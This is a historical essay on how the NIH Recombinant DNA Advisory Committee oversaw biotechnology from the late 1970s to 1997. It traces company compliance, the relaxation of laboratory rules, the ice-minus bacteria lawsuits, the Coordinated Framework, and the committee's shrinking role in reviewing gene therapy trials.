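Most of the speakers at that meeting wanted the regulatory agencies to take over, so the disagreement was mainly about what to do until then. Many members thought the RAC was filling a gap. The Interagency Committee had been studying industrial regulation since January 1980 without deciding what it could do. In September 1980 Eula Bingham, the head of the federal workplace-safety agency, estimated that the agency would need about two years to settle its policy. The EPA was still paying for studies of the risks. If the RAC had stopped its reviews, Lilly and the companies behind it could have gone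 ahead without anyone in the federal government looking at their large-scale plans first.

King's description seems too harsh for the first insulin reviews. The committee saw detailed plans and sent people to the plant, and Lilly did not exceed ten litres until NIH agreed. The stamp of approval also gave the committee some leverage, because a company selling a new product to a nervous public wanted it. But her objection became stronger three months after she made it. In September 1980 the committee stopped asking about equipment and left oversight of the factory to the company's own committee, so the stamp of approval covered less than the public was likely to think.

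### What the record of compliance can tell us

In 1977, when companies assured *Chemical & Engineering News* that they were complying, probably fewer than a dozen were supporting recombinant DNA research or had firm plans to start. By mid-1983, according to Talbot, 51 companies had registered biosafety committees with NIH. NIH had also approved companies' large-scale projects for human insulin, growth hormone, interferon and somatostatin (a hormone that suppresses the release of other hormones).

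Fifty-one registrations is a respectable number for a scheme with no penalties, but Talbot does not give the total number of companies in the field, so we cannot calculate the share that registered. The number also does not show whether laboratories followed the rules. Registering a committee meant sending NIH a list of members who met its requirements, and a company could do that in good faith while one of its scientists ignored the rules.

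Better evidence comes from cases where compliance was a burden to companies. Johnson recalled that Lilly stopped its recombinant DNA work during the scientists' moratorium and did not resume until after Asilomar, before any Guidelines existed. Some drug companies accepted delays while they built better containment. Two European groups gained about a year's head start on the hepatitis B virus because the Guidelines prohibited cloning it in the United States. The ban would have put American companies at less of a disadvantage if they had been ignoring it. The Office of Technology Assessment described its information on such burdens as scanty, and its examples come disproportionately from the drug industry, where compliance was easiest.

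The same office reported in 1981 that there was no evidence of non-compliance by companies. It knew of three violations of the Guidelines altogether, none of which had threatened health or the environment. NIH had accepted that misunderstandings explained the first two and was still investigating the third.

The lack of commercial cases is weak evidence that companies complied. Universities were much easier to catch, so NIH would have heard mostly about them even if companies had broken the rules just as often. Students passed through university laboratories and learned what was going on, and the scientists published their methods. In the third case, the investigator's own graduate students seem to have been the first to raise questions. Universities also had to make their biosafety committees' minutes available to the public and report significant violations to NIH. Company scientists had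 jobs to protect and secrets to keep, and their employers had no duty to report anything.

Even in universities, the official count was probably too low. A science writer who spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976 found sloppy procedures, and wrote that among the younger researchers it seemed almost chic not to know the rules. A Senate report in August 1978 said it was clear that most scientists had followed the Guidelines conscientiously, but that others had relied on their own judgement of what was safe instead of NIH's.

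The best-known university breach happened in early 1977, during the race to clone insulin, when scientists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) cloned the rat insulin gene using pBR322, a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. The journal *Science* made the episode public that September. UCSF depended on NIH grants, so the Guidelines applied to it in full, but its scientists still broke them under the pressure of competition. Companies were in the same race, with more money at stake and less to fear from NIH. At least one of them probably did something similar, although no such case is on record from those years.

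The commercial case people cite most often, a vaccine for pigs, is a poor example of a company breaking the Guidelines. The vaccine was for pseudorabies, a herpes infection that can kill weak piglets within two days. Saul Kit, a virologist at Baylor in Texas, removed a gene from the virus to make a live vaccine that would not spread to other livestock. His company, Novagene, perfected it and licensed it to Biologics Corporation of Omaha. On 9 October 1985 a veterinarian in Illinois began injecting piglets on a local farm. The trial covered 500 piglets and then 1,000 sows, and veterinarians in three other states ran similar tests.

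In April 1986, news organisations reported that engineered viruses had been in use on farms for six months, which almost nobody had noticed. The companies had government approval, as the US Department of Agriculture had authorised the trials and then licensed the vaccine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Genetics Issue*. The dispute was over how the department had made these decisions, since its regulatory officials had hardly consulted its scientists. The department suspended sales and allowed them again later that month. Jeremy Rifkin, the best-known opponent of genetic engineering, sued to stop the sales on the grounds that the department had ignored its own rules, not that the vaccine was unsafe.

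Whether anyone also broke the NIH Guidelines depends on whose research it was. If the trials counted as Baylor's, and Baylor had NIH money for recombinant DNA work, the Guidelines applied. If they belonged to Novagene or Biologics, and those companies had no such money, the Guidelines did not apply. Kit worked on both the university and the company side. The newspaper did not report any NIH finding on the question. A clearer case of commercial misconduct emerged at about the same time, when the EPA withdrew a company's permission for a field test because the company had already injected its engineered bacteria into trees on its roof, but that case was between the company and a regulator.

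The pig vaccine did lead to a dispute about safety data. Novagene had also licensed a vaccine to TechAmerica, a Kansas company, and sued it for failing to market the product. Shulman's *Firms Battle in Court Over Safety of Vaccine* reports that TechAmerica responded by alleging fraud. It claimed that in 1984 Novagene had misrepresented whether the weakened virus could become dangerous again, how safe it was for pregnant sows, and how much of it vaccinated animals shed. TechAmerica was defending itself against a lawsuit, and its allegations may have been wrong. But they concerned what a safety reviewer would most want to know about a live vaccine, and TechAmerica said it had been misled even though it had a contract and money at stake. A committee reviewing the same data under Part VI would also have had to rely on the developer, with no power to demand anything the developer left out.

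## How did the committee lose its role in laboratories, factories and field tests?

Between 1978 and 1986 the RAC gave up or lost most of its work. It willingly gave up reviewing laboratory research because most biologists had come to believe that the research was safe, and it stopped reviewing factories soon afterwards. It continued to review field tests until a court found that NIH had neglected the environmental risks and agencies with legal powers took over.

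### Laboratories

The December 1978 edition of the Guidelines finally included a procedure for revising them. NIH had to publish any proposed change at least 30 days before a RAC meeting, the committee discussed it in public, and the director then decided. Johnson lists the later editions, and Hoffmann's *The Biotechnology Revolution and Its Regulatory Evolution* (1989) is the source for the details of the first and last.

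| Edition | Main changes |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for many experiments; no rules at all for those NIH thought least hazardous; the director could grant exceptions to the bans |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many experiments in *E. coli* K-12; in many cases scientists had to notify only their local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower physical containment for more experiments; less paperwork |
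| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Many more exemptions; environmental release allowed with approval from NIH and the local committee |

The July 1981 exemption had the largest effect, because about 80 percent of recombinant DNA studies used K-12. The RAC voted for it in response to letters to NIH about the rules from representatives of the local biosafety committees. By the mid-1980s, nearly 90 percent of experiments were exempt, according to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*. The biologist looking for a chicken gene in 1976 could generally have done the same work in K-12 five years later without asking NIH for anything.

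NIH also knew less about the experiments that the Guidelines still covered. Until 1980 each university had to send NIH an agreement describing every project and certifying that it met the Guidelines. Once NIH dropped this requirement, Hoffmann writes, the only monitoring left was a duty to report significant violations, accidents and problems interpreting the rules.

The most direct evidence for relaxing the rules came from experiments that tried to produce the harm people feared. Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe, virologists at NIH, worked with polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice. Their group put polyoma DNA into K-12 on plasmids, then fed the bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. The mice did not become infected. The experiment was close to the one Pollack had objected to in 1971, and its result was good evidence that K-12 was a poor way to spread a tumour virus. But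 the group tested only one virus in one feeble host, so the result was little evidence about hardier microbes.

Scientists could also point to years of experience. Alexander Rich of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in the mid-1980s that laboratories worldwide had done between 100,000 and a million recombinant DNA experiments without anyone catching so much as a cold. That record makes it look very unlikely that such experiments would create a germ capable of causing a serious epidemic. It is weaker evidence about mild illness, which people might not have traced to a laboratory, and about organisms designed to survive outdoors, which hardly anyone had made yet.

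In April 1981 the committee considered going much further by turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code of practice. David Baltimore, a virologist who had signed the 1974 letter, and the geneticist Allan Campbell had proposed the change. Most experiments would have needed less containment. NIH would no longer have punished anyone for breaking the rules, so compliance would have been voluntary for universities, as it already was for companies.

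A working group chaired by the microbiologist Susan Gottesman considered the idea that summer and rejected making compliance voluntary. In September Baltimore offered a compromise, which the committee amended and published in December. Compliance would still be voluntary, and warnings against cloning toxin genes or giving microbes new drug resistance would replace the remaining bans. Three days later NIH published an alternative from Gottesman, which would keep the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and require advance review of certain experiments. In February 1982 the committee chose Gottesman's version by 17 votes to 3.

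Hoffmann attributes the retreat from a voluntary code to "significant criticism". Gottesman's version also placed little burden on scientists, since it exempted many more experiments. It kept the local committees and NIH's power to cut off funding to an institution that ignored the rules, both of which would have been hard to restore after an accident. Some towns and states had also written the Guidelines into their own laws. If NIH had made the Guidelines voluntary, those places might have started writing their own rules, as Fredrickson had feared in 1977.

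### Factories

The RAC had stopped asking companies about their equipment in September 1980, but it still reviewed plans to exceed the ten-litre limit. By 1984 this review had gone too. Hoffmann reports that only four kinds of experiment then needed approval from both the RAC and a local committee:

- cloning genes for extremely potent toxins;
- giving microbes a drug resistance they lacked, where that could spoil a treatment;
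- releasing engineered organisms into the environment;
- putting recombinant DNA into people.

Large volumes were not on the list, so a company scaling up as Lilly had in 1980 now needed at most the approval of its own biosafety committee, and compliance with that requirement was voluntary.

NIH had little desire to keep this role. Bernadine Healy, formerly of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the symposium behind the National Academies account that the RAC was "neither equipped nor desirous" of reviewing commercial products across the government. NIH's expertise was in basic biomedical research, and other agencies already had legal responsibility for foods, drugs and chemicals. The laboratory exemptions had also weakened the case for reviewing factories, because it was awkward to exempt university work with E. coli K-12 as too safe to regulate while requiring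 a drug company to apply each time it moved to a larger tank.

For medicines, the FDA covered part of the gap. Harry Meyer, who ran its centre for drugs and biologics, said that the agency studied the manufacturing process whenever it reviewed a new drug. It also inspected factories before licensing vaccines and other biological products. But its main concern was whether the product was safe for patients. Other agencies were responsible for judging whether the bacteria could harm workers or neighbours. In 1986 the federal workplace-safety agency announced that its existing powers were sufficient and that it needed no new rules.

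Ending scale-up review was probably reasonable for K-12, given the polyoma results and the experience with insulin. It was harder to justify for other organisms that companies might use next, because NIH would no longer necessarily hear about them.

### The ice-minus bacteria

Field tests raised a different problem, because an organism meant to protect crops has to survive outdoors. The 1976 Guidelines banned all releases. The 1978 edition let the NIH director make exceptions on the RAC's advice, and the director suggested that the committee draw up standards for granting them. Five years later the committee still had none. The D.C. Circuit set out this history in *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985).

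NIH approved three releases between 1981 and 1983. The first was a field of corn modified at Stanford to store more protein, and the second was a plot of tomato and tobacco plants from Cornell. Both projects ran into technical trouble, and neither was planted. The third came from Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, plant pathologists at the University of California, Berkeley.

Lindow and Panopoulos worked with *Pseudomonas syringae*, a bacterium common on leaves that makes a protein on which ice crystals form. Plants that carry the bacterium freeze sooner. The two researchers deleted the gene for the protein and planned to spray the altered "ice-minus" bacteria onto potatoes, tomatoes and beans. If these bacteria crowded out the ordinary ones, the crop might survive temperatures as low as 23°F (−5°C). Bacteria without the protein already existed in nature, which made the proposal seem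 fairly harmless, but the researchers expected theirs to be more stable and more competitive.

In October 1982, RAC members considering Lindow and Panopoulos's plan asked about the number of test sites, the lack of information and the possible effect on rainfall. They then voted seven to five, with two abstentions, to recommend approval. The director decided to wait. Lindow and Panopoulos cut the plan from six sites to one, and in April 1983 the committee approved it by 19 votes to none.

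In September 1983 Rifkin's organisation, the Foundation on Economic Trends, and several other plaintiffs sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. An agency first writes a short environmental assessment, and must prepare a full impact statement if the assessment points to significant effects. NIH had written neither for this experiment. In May 1984, about a week before the spraying was due to start, Judge John Sirica blocked it and barred NIH from approving any other releases.

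In February 1985, the appeals court upheld the block on the Berkeley experiment and harshly criticized the review. The only recorded discussion of whether the bacteria might spread was one sentence in the RAC's minutes, to the effect that wind or insects might carry a few of them but that they would struggle to survive. A committee member had taken it almost word for word from the researchers' own proposal. Nobody had recorded what would happen if some did survive. But the court lifted the wider ban, so NIH could approve other releases if it assessed each one properly and at least considered a study of releases in general.

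One of the judges, George MacKinnon, agreed with the result but was much more sympathetic to the committee. He thought scientists who knew the field could reasonably see no risk in releasing bacteria so similar to those already present. The first, close vote had also led to a smaller experiment, which suggests that the members were paying attention. MacKinnon blamed the foundation for staying silent when NIH invited comments and then holding up the research in court.

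He was probably right about the bacteria. The EPA later examined very similar ones in detail and also concluded that they posed no hazard. But the RAC was supposed to check the researchers' reasoning, and on the most important point it had copied that reasoning. A House subcommittee reported in February 1984 that the committee had neither the expertise nor the jurisdiction to judge environmental hazards well. NIH could add expertise by appointing an ecologist, but that would not give the committee jurisdiction.

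### A company with the same idea

The lawsuit stopped a university because the university took NIH money, but it did not restrict companies. Sirica had refused to block NIH's reviews of experiments that companies submitted voluntarily, and the foundation went back to court to block them. Another judge, Aubrey Robinson, rejected its request in June 1985. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet quoted Robinson as finding "no legal grounds to compel NIH to regulate private firms".

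Advanced Genetic Sciences (AGS), a small company in Oakland, California, wanted to sell ice-minus bacteria under the name Frostban. Lindow's laboratory had supplied the company with material, according to The Scientist's *Release Also Frees Scientist*. AGS was not bound by NIH funding conditions, but it still needed permission from the EPA. The agency treated Frostban as a pesticide because it was meant to displace a harmful microbe, and federal pesticide law applied to everyone.

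According to EPA (1985), AGS notified the agency of its plans in November 1984, shortly after the agency announced an interim policy on small field tests. In February 1985 the agency replied that AGS would need a permit and asked for more information. AGS applied in July and received its permits on 14 November, after outside scientific review and public comment. It planned to spray eight trillion bacteria on 2,400 strawberry plants, on a fifth of an acre surrounded by 15 metres of bare soil. An EPA observer would attend, and samples would be taken for a year or more.

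The EPA asked for the kind of evidence that NIH had failed to consider. AGS had to show how far the bacteria would drift, whether they could outcompete natural ones beyond the plot, and whether they caused plant disease. Rifkin's foundation sued again, but in March 1986 a federal court found that this permit complied with the law.

In February 1986 it emerged that AGS had injected the bacteria into roughly 50 fruit trees on the roof of its headquarters about a year earlier, without telling the EPA. AGS argued that the bark had kept the bacteria inside the trees. The agency replied that the bacteria could leak out in the sap and be spread by insects feeding on it, according to Synapse's *Frosty plants* (2024).

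One of the trees had developed a canker, a plant disease, and AGS had not mentioned it when applying for the permit. The agency said the company had "knowingly falsified" its application. In March it proposed a fine of $20,000 and suspended the permit until AGS repeated the tree tests indoors, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sends biotech industry a warning to obey federal rules*. It later reduced the fine to $13,000 and the charge to giving inadequate details of the testing method, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1988).

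The suspension harmed AGS more than the small fine did. AGS did not get its permit back until February 1987, although local opposition would have delayed the test anyway, since Monterey County had banned it. The EPA had approved the application without knowing about the trees, so the episode does not show that it was good at detecting violations. Its advantage over NIH was that it could investigate a private company afterwards and stop its experiment. Richard Godown, who ran the industry's main trade group, said the lesson for companies was "When in doubt, call EPA."

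AGS finally sprayed its strawberries near Brentwood on 24 April 1987, after vandals had uprooted many of the plants. Lindow and Panopoulos, who had also needed an EPA permit, planted their treated potatoes at Tulelake five days later, four years after the RAC's unanimous vote.

### The Coordinated Framework

In 1984 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy proposed a plan for dividing the regulation of biotechnology among federal agencies. The final version, the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, appeared on 26 June 1986. It relied on existing statutes rather than new law and divided products among the agencies by intended use. Where two agencies overlapped, one would take the lead. The table simplifies the divisions described by the Office of Technology Assessment.

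| Product | Main agency | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines, medical devices, most foods and food additives | FDA | Food and drug law |
| Microbes used as pesticides | EPA | Pesticide law |
| Microbes for other uses that combine DNA from different genera | EPA | Toxic Substances Control Act |
| Crops, farm animals and animal vaccines | Department of Agriculture | Laws on plant pests and animal vaccines |

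Several of these laws already existed in 1977, when the Interagency Committee asked Congress for a new one. Since then, the EPA had put aside its doubts about applying the Toxic Substances Control Act to living bacteria. Regulating under existing laws had also become easier because the Framework dealt mainly with products and field tests, and most laboratory work no longer seemed to need a regulator.

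The original plan included a central scientific committee in the health department, similar to the RAC, to advise all the agencies. The White House dropped the idea and instead set up a committee of officials to coordinate policy and look for gaps.

Companies had good reasons to prefer the agencies. A company needed the EPA's or the FDA's permission to sell certain products, and it gained little from a second review by the RAC. The committee met only four times a year and could not give legal permission. Some companies had already begun to skip it. Industry also wanted the public to trust whoever approved its products. Monsanto was ready to test an engineered pesticide in 1984 but waited for the government to publish its proposals, then applied to the EPA. It was still waiting in 1988 because the agency had asked for more data.

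The new arrangement kept some of the old weaknesses. The Department of Agriculture was legally required to distribute new and valuable seeds and plants, so it was promoting a technology that it also regulated. Chargaff had made the same complaint about NIH. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA had only 90 days to consider a notice, and critics doubted that this was long enough.

The RAC lost its role in field tests gradually. The EPA began reviewing the Berkeley experiment in 1984, and in 1986 the EPA and the Department of Agriculture took charge of field tests. But that spring the RAC was still one of the bodies that approved the first authorised planting of an engineered crop, 200 tobacco seedlings in Wisconsin, and the Guidelines still required RAC approval for releases. Within months, Ciba-Geigy and Rohm and Haas were submitting their own engineered tobacco to the Department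 of Agriculture for review.

What remained of NIH's authority was hard to apply. In October 1986 an NIH committee looked into Kit's pig vaccine and could not say clearly whether the Guidelines covered it. It found the wording ambiguous on whether the vaccine contained recombinant DNA and whether injecting pigs counted as a release. In January 1987 NIH ruled on a rabies vaccine that the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia had supplied for a cattle trial in Argentina without approval from the US or Argentine government. Wistar's vaccine research had federal funding, but the institute said private money had paid for the trial, and NIH found no violation.

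The agencies' legal powers had limits too. In June 1987 Gary Strobel, a plant pathologist at Montana State University, injected 14 trees with the fungus that causes Dutch elm disease, after treating half of them with engineered bacteria meant to protect against it. Strobel had not asked the EPA for permission or told the university's biosafety committee. The most severe penalty the EPA could impose under pesticide law was a written warning. Strobel cut down the trees in September, and in January 1988 NIH decided that the experiment had not broken its Guidelines.

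## Why did gene therapy make the committee a gatekeeper again, and why did NIH end that role in 1997?

By 1982 the RAC was running short of work, because most laboratory research no longer needed its attention. That November a presidential commission on medical ethics published *Splicing Life*, a report on genetic engineering in human beings. According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, the report suggested that the committee start reviewing plans to put DNA into patients. This research is called human gene transfer, or gene therapy when the aim is to treat a disease.

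Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, had already attempted gene therapy in 1980, on two patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. He treated one in Italy and the other in Israel. His institutional review board, the local committee that protects research subjects, had rejected the plan. *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* recounts that Cline lost all his federal research funding. NIH used the same kind of penalty to enforce the Guidelines, but Cline lost his funding only after he had treated both patients.

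In April 1983 the RAC agreed to help NIH respond to *Splicing Life*. A working group met that June and December and recommended that the RAC oversee the first human trials. Under its plan, which NIH published in January 1984, a subcommittee would review each proposal before the full committee did. The timeline in the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) shows that the FDA also decided in 1984 to regulate gene therapy products. Both agencies therefore claimed authority over the same trials from the start. The FDA had statutory authority over trials whoever funded them, while NIH's authority still depended on its grants.

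### What an investigator had to submit

The working group finished its list of questions for investigators, the "Points to Consider", in 1985. NIH revised it several times, and a later version appears in NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1995). By then an investigator had to send a trial plan of up to 20 pages, the patients' consent form, approvals from the local biosafety committee and review board, and the complete DNA sequence of the vector on floppy disks. The investigator also had five pages to answer dozens of questions, including these:

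- Why is this disease a good candidate for gene therapy, and what other treatments exist?
- What share of the target cells take up the new gene, and how stable is it once there?
- Could the gene reach the patient's eggs or sperm, or spread to relatives and hospital staff?
- How will the investigators choose patients if more people volunteer than the trial can take?
- What will they examine if a patient dies?

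The committee would not consider any plan to alter the germ line, meaning eggs, sperm or the cells that produce them, because children would inherit the change.

At first nobody applied. The subcommittee cancelled meetings and worked through a practice proposal to learn how to review a real one.

### The first trials

The first plan the committee approved used an added gene to track cells, not to treat disease. Steven Rosenberg of the National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, was taking immune cells out of patients' tumours, growing them in the laboratory and putting them back. He wanted to know why this helped some patients and not others. He and French Anderson, from another NIH institute, proposed adding a gene for resistance to the antibiotic neomycin to some of the cells so that they could find those cells later.

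The trial would enroll ten patients who were expected to live no more than 90 days. Some members wanted more animal studies first, but the majority thought the risk acceptable for people so ill, according to The Cancer Letter's *Realities Of The 1989 Budget* (1988). The Institute of Medicine notes that the investigators' reluctance to provide safety information the committee had asked for also caused controversy.

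On 18 October 1988 the NIH director, James Wyngaarden, refused to act on a split vote and asked for unanimity. Rosenberg recalled in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies* that he thought this strange, because he could almost never get unanimous agreement on a contentious question even in his own group. He and his colleagues supplied more data, and in December the committee approved the trial 13 to 0, with one abstention. Jeremy Rifkin then sued, arguing that the review had been inadequate. NIH settled the case, and the first patient received marked cells on 22 May 1989.

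In July 1990 the committee considered two plans from NIH's own scientists that were meant to lead to treatments. NIH's *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee* (1990) record how it handled them.

The first was for children who have almost no working immune system because they lack the enzyme adenosine deaminase (ADA). The investigators planned to take immune cells from a child, add a working ADA gene and return the cells. A drug called PEG-ADA already supplied the enzyme, but only about a third of patients responded well to it.

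The subcommittee had tentatively approved this plan in June, with eight conditions. For example, the investigators had to stop if the therapy caused two deaths, warn more strongly about the risk of cancer, and produce the full data from an experiment in Milan. In that experiment, Claudio Bordignon had put cells from a child with ADA deficiency into mice with weak immune systems. The untreated cells did not survive, but cells with the added gene lasted about as well as normal ones.

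The reviewers saw two weaknesses in this evidence. Bordignon had used a different vector from the one in the NIH plan, and the child had done too well on PEG-ADA to qualify for the trial. They still found the result promising, and the full committee approved the trial by 16 votes to one. The first patient, a four-year-old girl, began treatment on 14 September. A month later, Anderson reported no side effects to the committee, according to NIH's *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* (1990).

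The second plan came from Rosenberg, who wanted to give cancer patients immune cells carrying the gene for tumour necrosis factor, a protein that can shrink tumours but is very toxic. The trial was designed to find the highest dose patients could tolerate. Charles Epstein, a committee member, pointed out that the consent form repeatedly referred to "treatments". He thought a patient without scientific training would sign it believing the study was meant to treat the cancer.

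Rosenberg had revised the form overnight. During the coffee break he worked on it again with Epstein and two advisers, and they agreed on a new opening and a separate section on the protein's dangers. The committee then approved the trial 17 to 0.

These reviews were far better than the one the appeals court had criticised in the ice-minus case, where the committee had copied the applicants' reasoning. Members questioned the animal data, and patients got a more honest consent form. Reporters from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and ABC News attended. The FDA still had to approve both trials, but experts in the field regarded the NIH vote as the crucial one, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Gene therapy wins OK to treat human disease*.

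However, the applicants were unusual. They worked for NIH, so it had the strongest possible control over them. Henry Miller, who attended for the FDA, ranked their applications in the top tenth of one percent of those he had seen. The first proposal from outside NIH came from St. Jude's hospital. It reached the subcommittee the day before the July meeting, and the subcommittee deferred a decision because the investigators had not supplied enough laboratory data.

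### How the review reached companies

NIH still had no authority over a company that took none of its money. But companies needed patients to test gene therapy, and many of the trials took place at universities and their hospitals, which had NIH grants.

The rule that brought company-funded cloning projects on a university campus under the Guidelines also applied to clinical trials. If a company developed a cancer treatment entirely with its own money and paid such a university's hospital to test it, the investigator there had to submit the trial to NIH.

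NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1997) sets out a second way a trial could come under the Guidelines. If an institution had developed the material with NIH money and then sponsored or took part in the human trial, the Guidelines applied wherever the trial took place. Taking part included a research collaboration or a contract, but not merely handing over the material.

Companies therefore appeared before the committee often, directly or through university scientists. At a September meeting in the early 1990s, the committee approved five trials that used vectors made by one company, Genetic Therapy, Inc. of Maryland, according to the Pink Sheet's *IL-4 "TUMOR VACCINE" GENE THERAPY TRIAL USING GTI VECTORS*. In June 1993 it unanimously approved a trial by another company, Viagene, in people infected with HIV. Viagene's formulation was confidential, so the approval depended on two members checking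 it privately, the Pink Sheet reported.

The committee and the industry also grew closer. Gerard McGarrity, who had chaired the 1990 meetings, was working for Genetic Therapy by June 1995, when 18 people from the company attended a single RAC meeting. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Minutes of Meeting* (1995) also mention a broad new patent on one form of gene therapy, which NIH owned and had licensed exclusively to Genetic Therapy. Chargaff had objected in the 1970s that NIH policed research it paid for, and by 1995 NIH also had a commercial tie to a company whose products its committee reviewed.

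Some trials did not need the committee's review. A company could avoid review by running its trial at a private clinic that had no NIH support for recombinant DNA research, provided that no NIH-funded developer of the material took part. It could also run the trial abroad on the same terms. Bordignon told the subcommittee that he could have gone ahead in Italy without any comparable review. The Guidelines also exempted some vaccine trials that another federal agency had approved.

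NIH only "encouraged" researchers not covered by its rules to use the Points to Consider. Leonard Post, a committee member who worked for the drug company Upjohn, said in October 1990 that many companies followed the Guidelines as a matter of policy. But he was talking about large-scale production. Following containment rules in a factory is much easier than letting a public committee question a clinical trial.

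### A retreat in steps

Complaints about delay began as soon as the committee approved the first treatments. At the July 1990 meeting, Rosenberg said that committees reviewing clinical trials usually met every two weeks or every month, but the RAC and its subcommittee met every four months. He thought this wait was unacceptable when a new development might help a patient. The committee responded that day by letting the two chairs approve minor changes between meetings.

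Over the next five years NIH cut back the review further. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) describes most of the steps below, and the Institute of Medicine describes the compassionate-use exemption.

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1992 | NIH merged the subcommittee into the RAC, which ended the double review; a "compassionate use" exemption let doctors treat individual patients without the regular review |
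| 1993 | Members could review single-patient plans in writing between the quarterly meetings |
| 1994 | For familiar kinds of trial that seemed to pose no significant risk, a few members reviewed the plan in writing and NIH staff approved it |
| 1995 | Trials without a new delivery method or target disease needed only the FDA's approval |

Some members thought the committee should go further. At one meeting in the early 1990s, they discussed exempting whole categories of trials and even declaring the committee obsolete, according to the trade newsletter BioWorld.

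Meanwhile the FDA was becoming more prominent. In 1993, in response to questions from industry, it published a description of its authority over gene therapy. The law required the agency to review every gene therapy trial before it began, whoever paid for it. This made it harder to explain to a company why it also needed an NIH committee's approval.

In July 1994 a national task force on AIDS drugs discussed a single application for NIH and the FDA, and the two agencies worked out a compromise called consolidated review. The investigator would send the same papers to both agencies, and their staff would decide, within 15 working days where possible, whether the plan was novel enough to need the committee's review. Companies had hoped to deal with the FDA alone. BioWorld reported that they didn't get this, partly because of legal problems at the FDA and partly because the committee was reluctant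 to give up its prominent role. But the committee approved the 1995 change, which ended its review of routine trials.

It is hard to judge how much delay the RAC caused. In June 1995, 11 trials had its approval only on conditions that the investigators had not yet met, and one of them had been waiting since June 1994. Some of the conditions concerned real hazards, and at least some of the waiting was worthwhile or the investigators' own doing. Two of the trials used a virus to deliver p53, a gene that normally helps to prevent cancer, and the investigators needed a sensitive test for mutant copies in each batch. In a third case, the investigators had not answered a letter from a company scientist who had raised a safety question three months earlier.

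### Varmus tries to abolish the committee

Harold Varmus, the NIH director, cared more about the quality of the science than about speed. In February 1995 he told a panel he had appointed to review the RAC that the committee's scientific reviews needed close evaluation, according to Pink Sheet's *QUALITY OF RAC SCIENTIFIC REVIEW OF GENE THERAPY PROTOCOLS QUESTIONED*. The panel, led by the biologist Inder Verma, reported that September, and its conclusions are in NIH's *Executive Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1995).

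Verma's panel wanted the committee to stop reviewing every trial, because these reviews duplicated the FDA's work and caused unnecessary delay. But the panel wanted public review to continue for unfamiliar risks, such as vectors made from dangerous human viruses or gene transfer to a fetus. It also asked Varmus to urge the FDA to lift many of its confidentiality rules for gene therapy, as the agency had already done for HIV products.

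On 8 July 1996 Varmus went much further than his panel and proposed to abolish the RAC and leave all approvals to the FDA. A new committee of six to ten people would advise NIH without voting on individual trials, and a series of conferences would discuss policy. NIH would keep its public database of trials.

NIH received 71 written comments. Of those that addressed abolition, 41 opposed it and 20 supported it. On the narrower question of ending the committee's approval of individual trials, opinion was almost even, with 24 against and 23 in favour. Industry backed the end of approvals by 11 to none, while patient and consumer groups opposed it by six to none. Academics split seven to seven. (NIH's figures for the groups add up to more than its totals, perhaps because several people signed some of the letters.)

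Four of the 12 industry comments on abolition opposed it, so a few companies apparently saw some value in a public forum, as long as it could not stop their trials. But the industry's main trade association supported abolition, arguing that companies had to go through two regulatory processes when one would be enough, according to BioWorld.

In November Varmus agreed not to abolish the committee. BioCentury's *RAC advocates win a compromise* attributes this to pressure from Congress and bioethicists. Under the revised plan, the committee would shrink from 25 members to 15 and would discuss novel trials in public, but it would no longer approve or reject them.

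### The argument over approval

On 9 December 1996 Varmus defended the plan to the committee in person, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Minutes of Meeting* (1996). He said that NIH was not a regulatory agency and that its approvals duplicated the FDA's. He also worried that people were overselling gene therapy to the public and treating NIH approval as a sign of excellent science, when the committee had only judged a trial safe enough to try.

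The second worry recalls Patricia King's objection in 1980 that the committee's approval would reassure people more than it should. It was also a better argument for Varmus than duplication, most of which had already ended because routine trials had needed only the FDA's approval since 1995. The new plan removed the committee's vote on novel trials, where a second opinion was most useful.

The members objected mainly because the FDA reviewed applications in private, to protect companies' proprietary information. Stephen Straus, an NIH scientist on the committee, said this secrecy made it essential for investigators to report to the RAC any harm to patients and any changes to their trials. Critics who had written to NIH also said that the FDA did not routinely consider ethical questions, and that it could ignore the committee once the committee had no vote.

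The RAC had not met for a year, so its members had just seen how the system worked without public review. During that year investigators had submitted 27 new trials, bringing the total to 167, including 94 gene therapies for cancer. Abbey Meyers, who represented people with rare diseases, complained that the FDA alone had reviewed several novel trials, including some with vectors made from poxviruses. Philip Noguchi of the FDA gave a reassuring promise that the agency would hold back a truly novel proposal, such as gene therapy on a fetus, until the public had discussed it, but this was only an official's statement at a meeting.

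Joseph Glorioso of the University of Pittsburgh asked who would check whether the trials were scientifically worthwhile. He said companies were sponsoring university trials that produced poor information, and local review boards were approving them. Varmus replied that NIH had no direct part in decisions to fund privately sponsored trials, but that the committee could summarise the results of those run with NIH-funded institutions. If the committee stopped approving trials, NIH would no longer be endorsing weak ones, but they could still go ahead.

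Robertson Parkman, one of the most experienced members, doubted that the final vote mattered much. He had helped to review the first treatments in 1990, and he thought the committee's criticisms, and what investigators did about them, were more important. The 1990 reviews partly support his view, since their most useful results were changes to the plans and the consent forms, but the investigators made those changes while waiting for a vote. Karen Rothenberg, a law professor on the committee, wanted the new process to have some "teeth".

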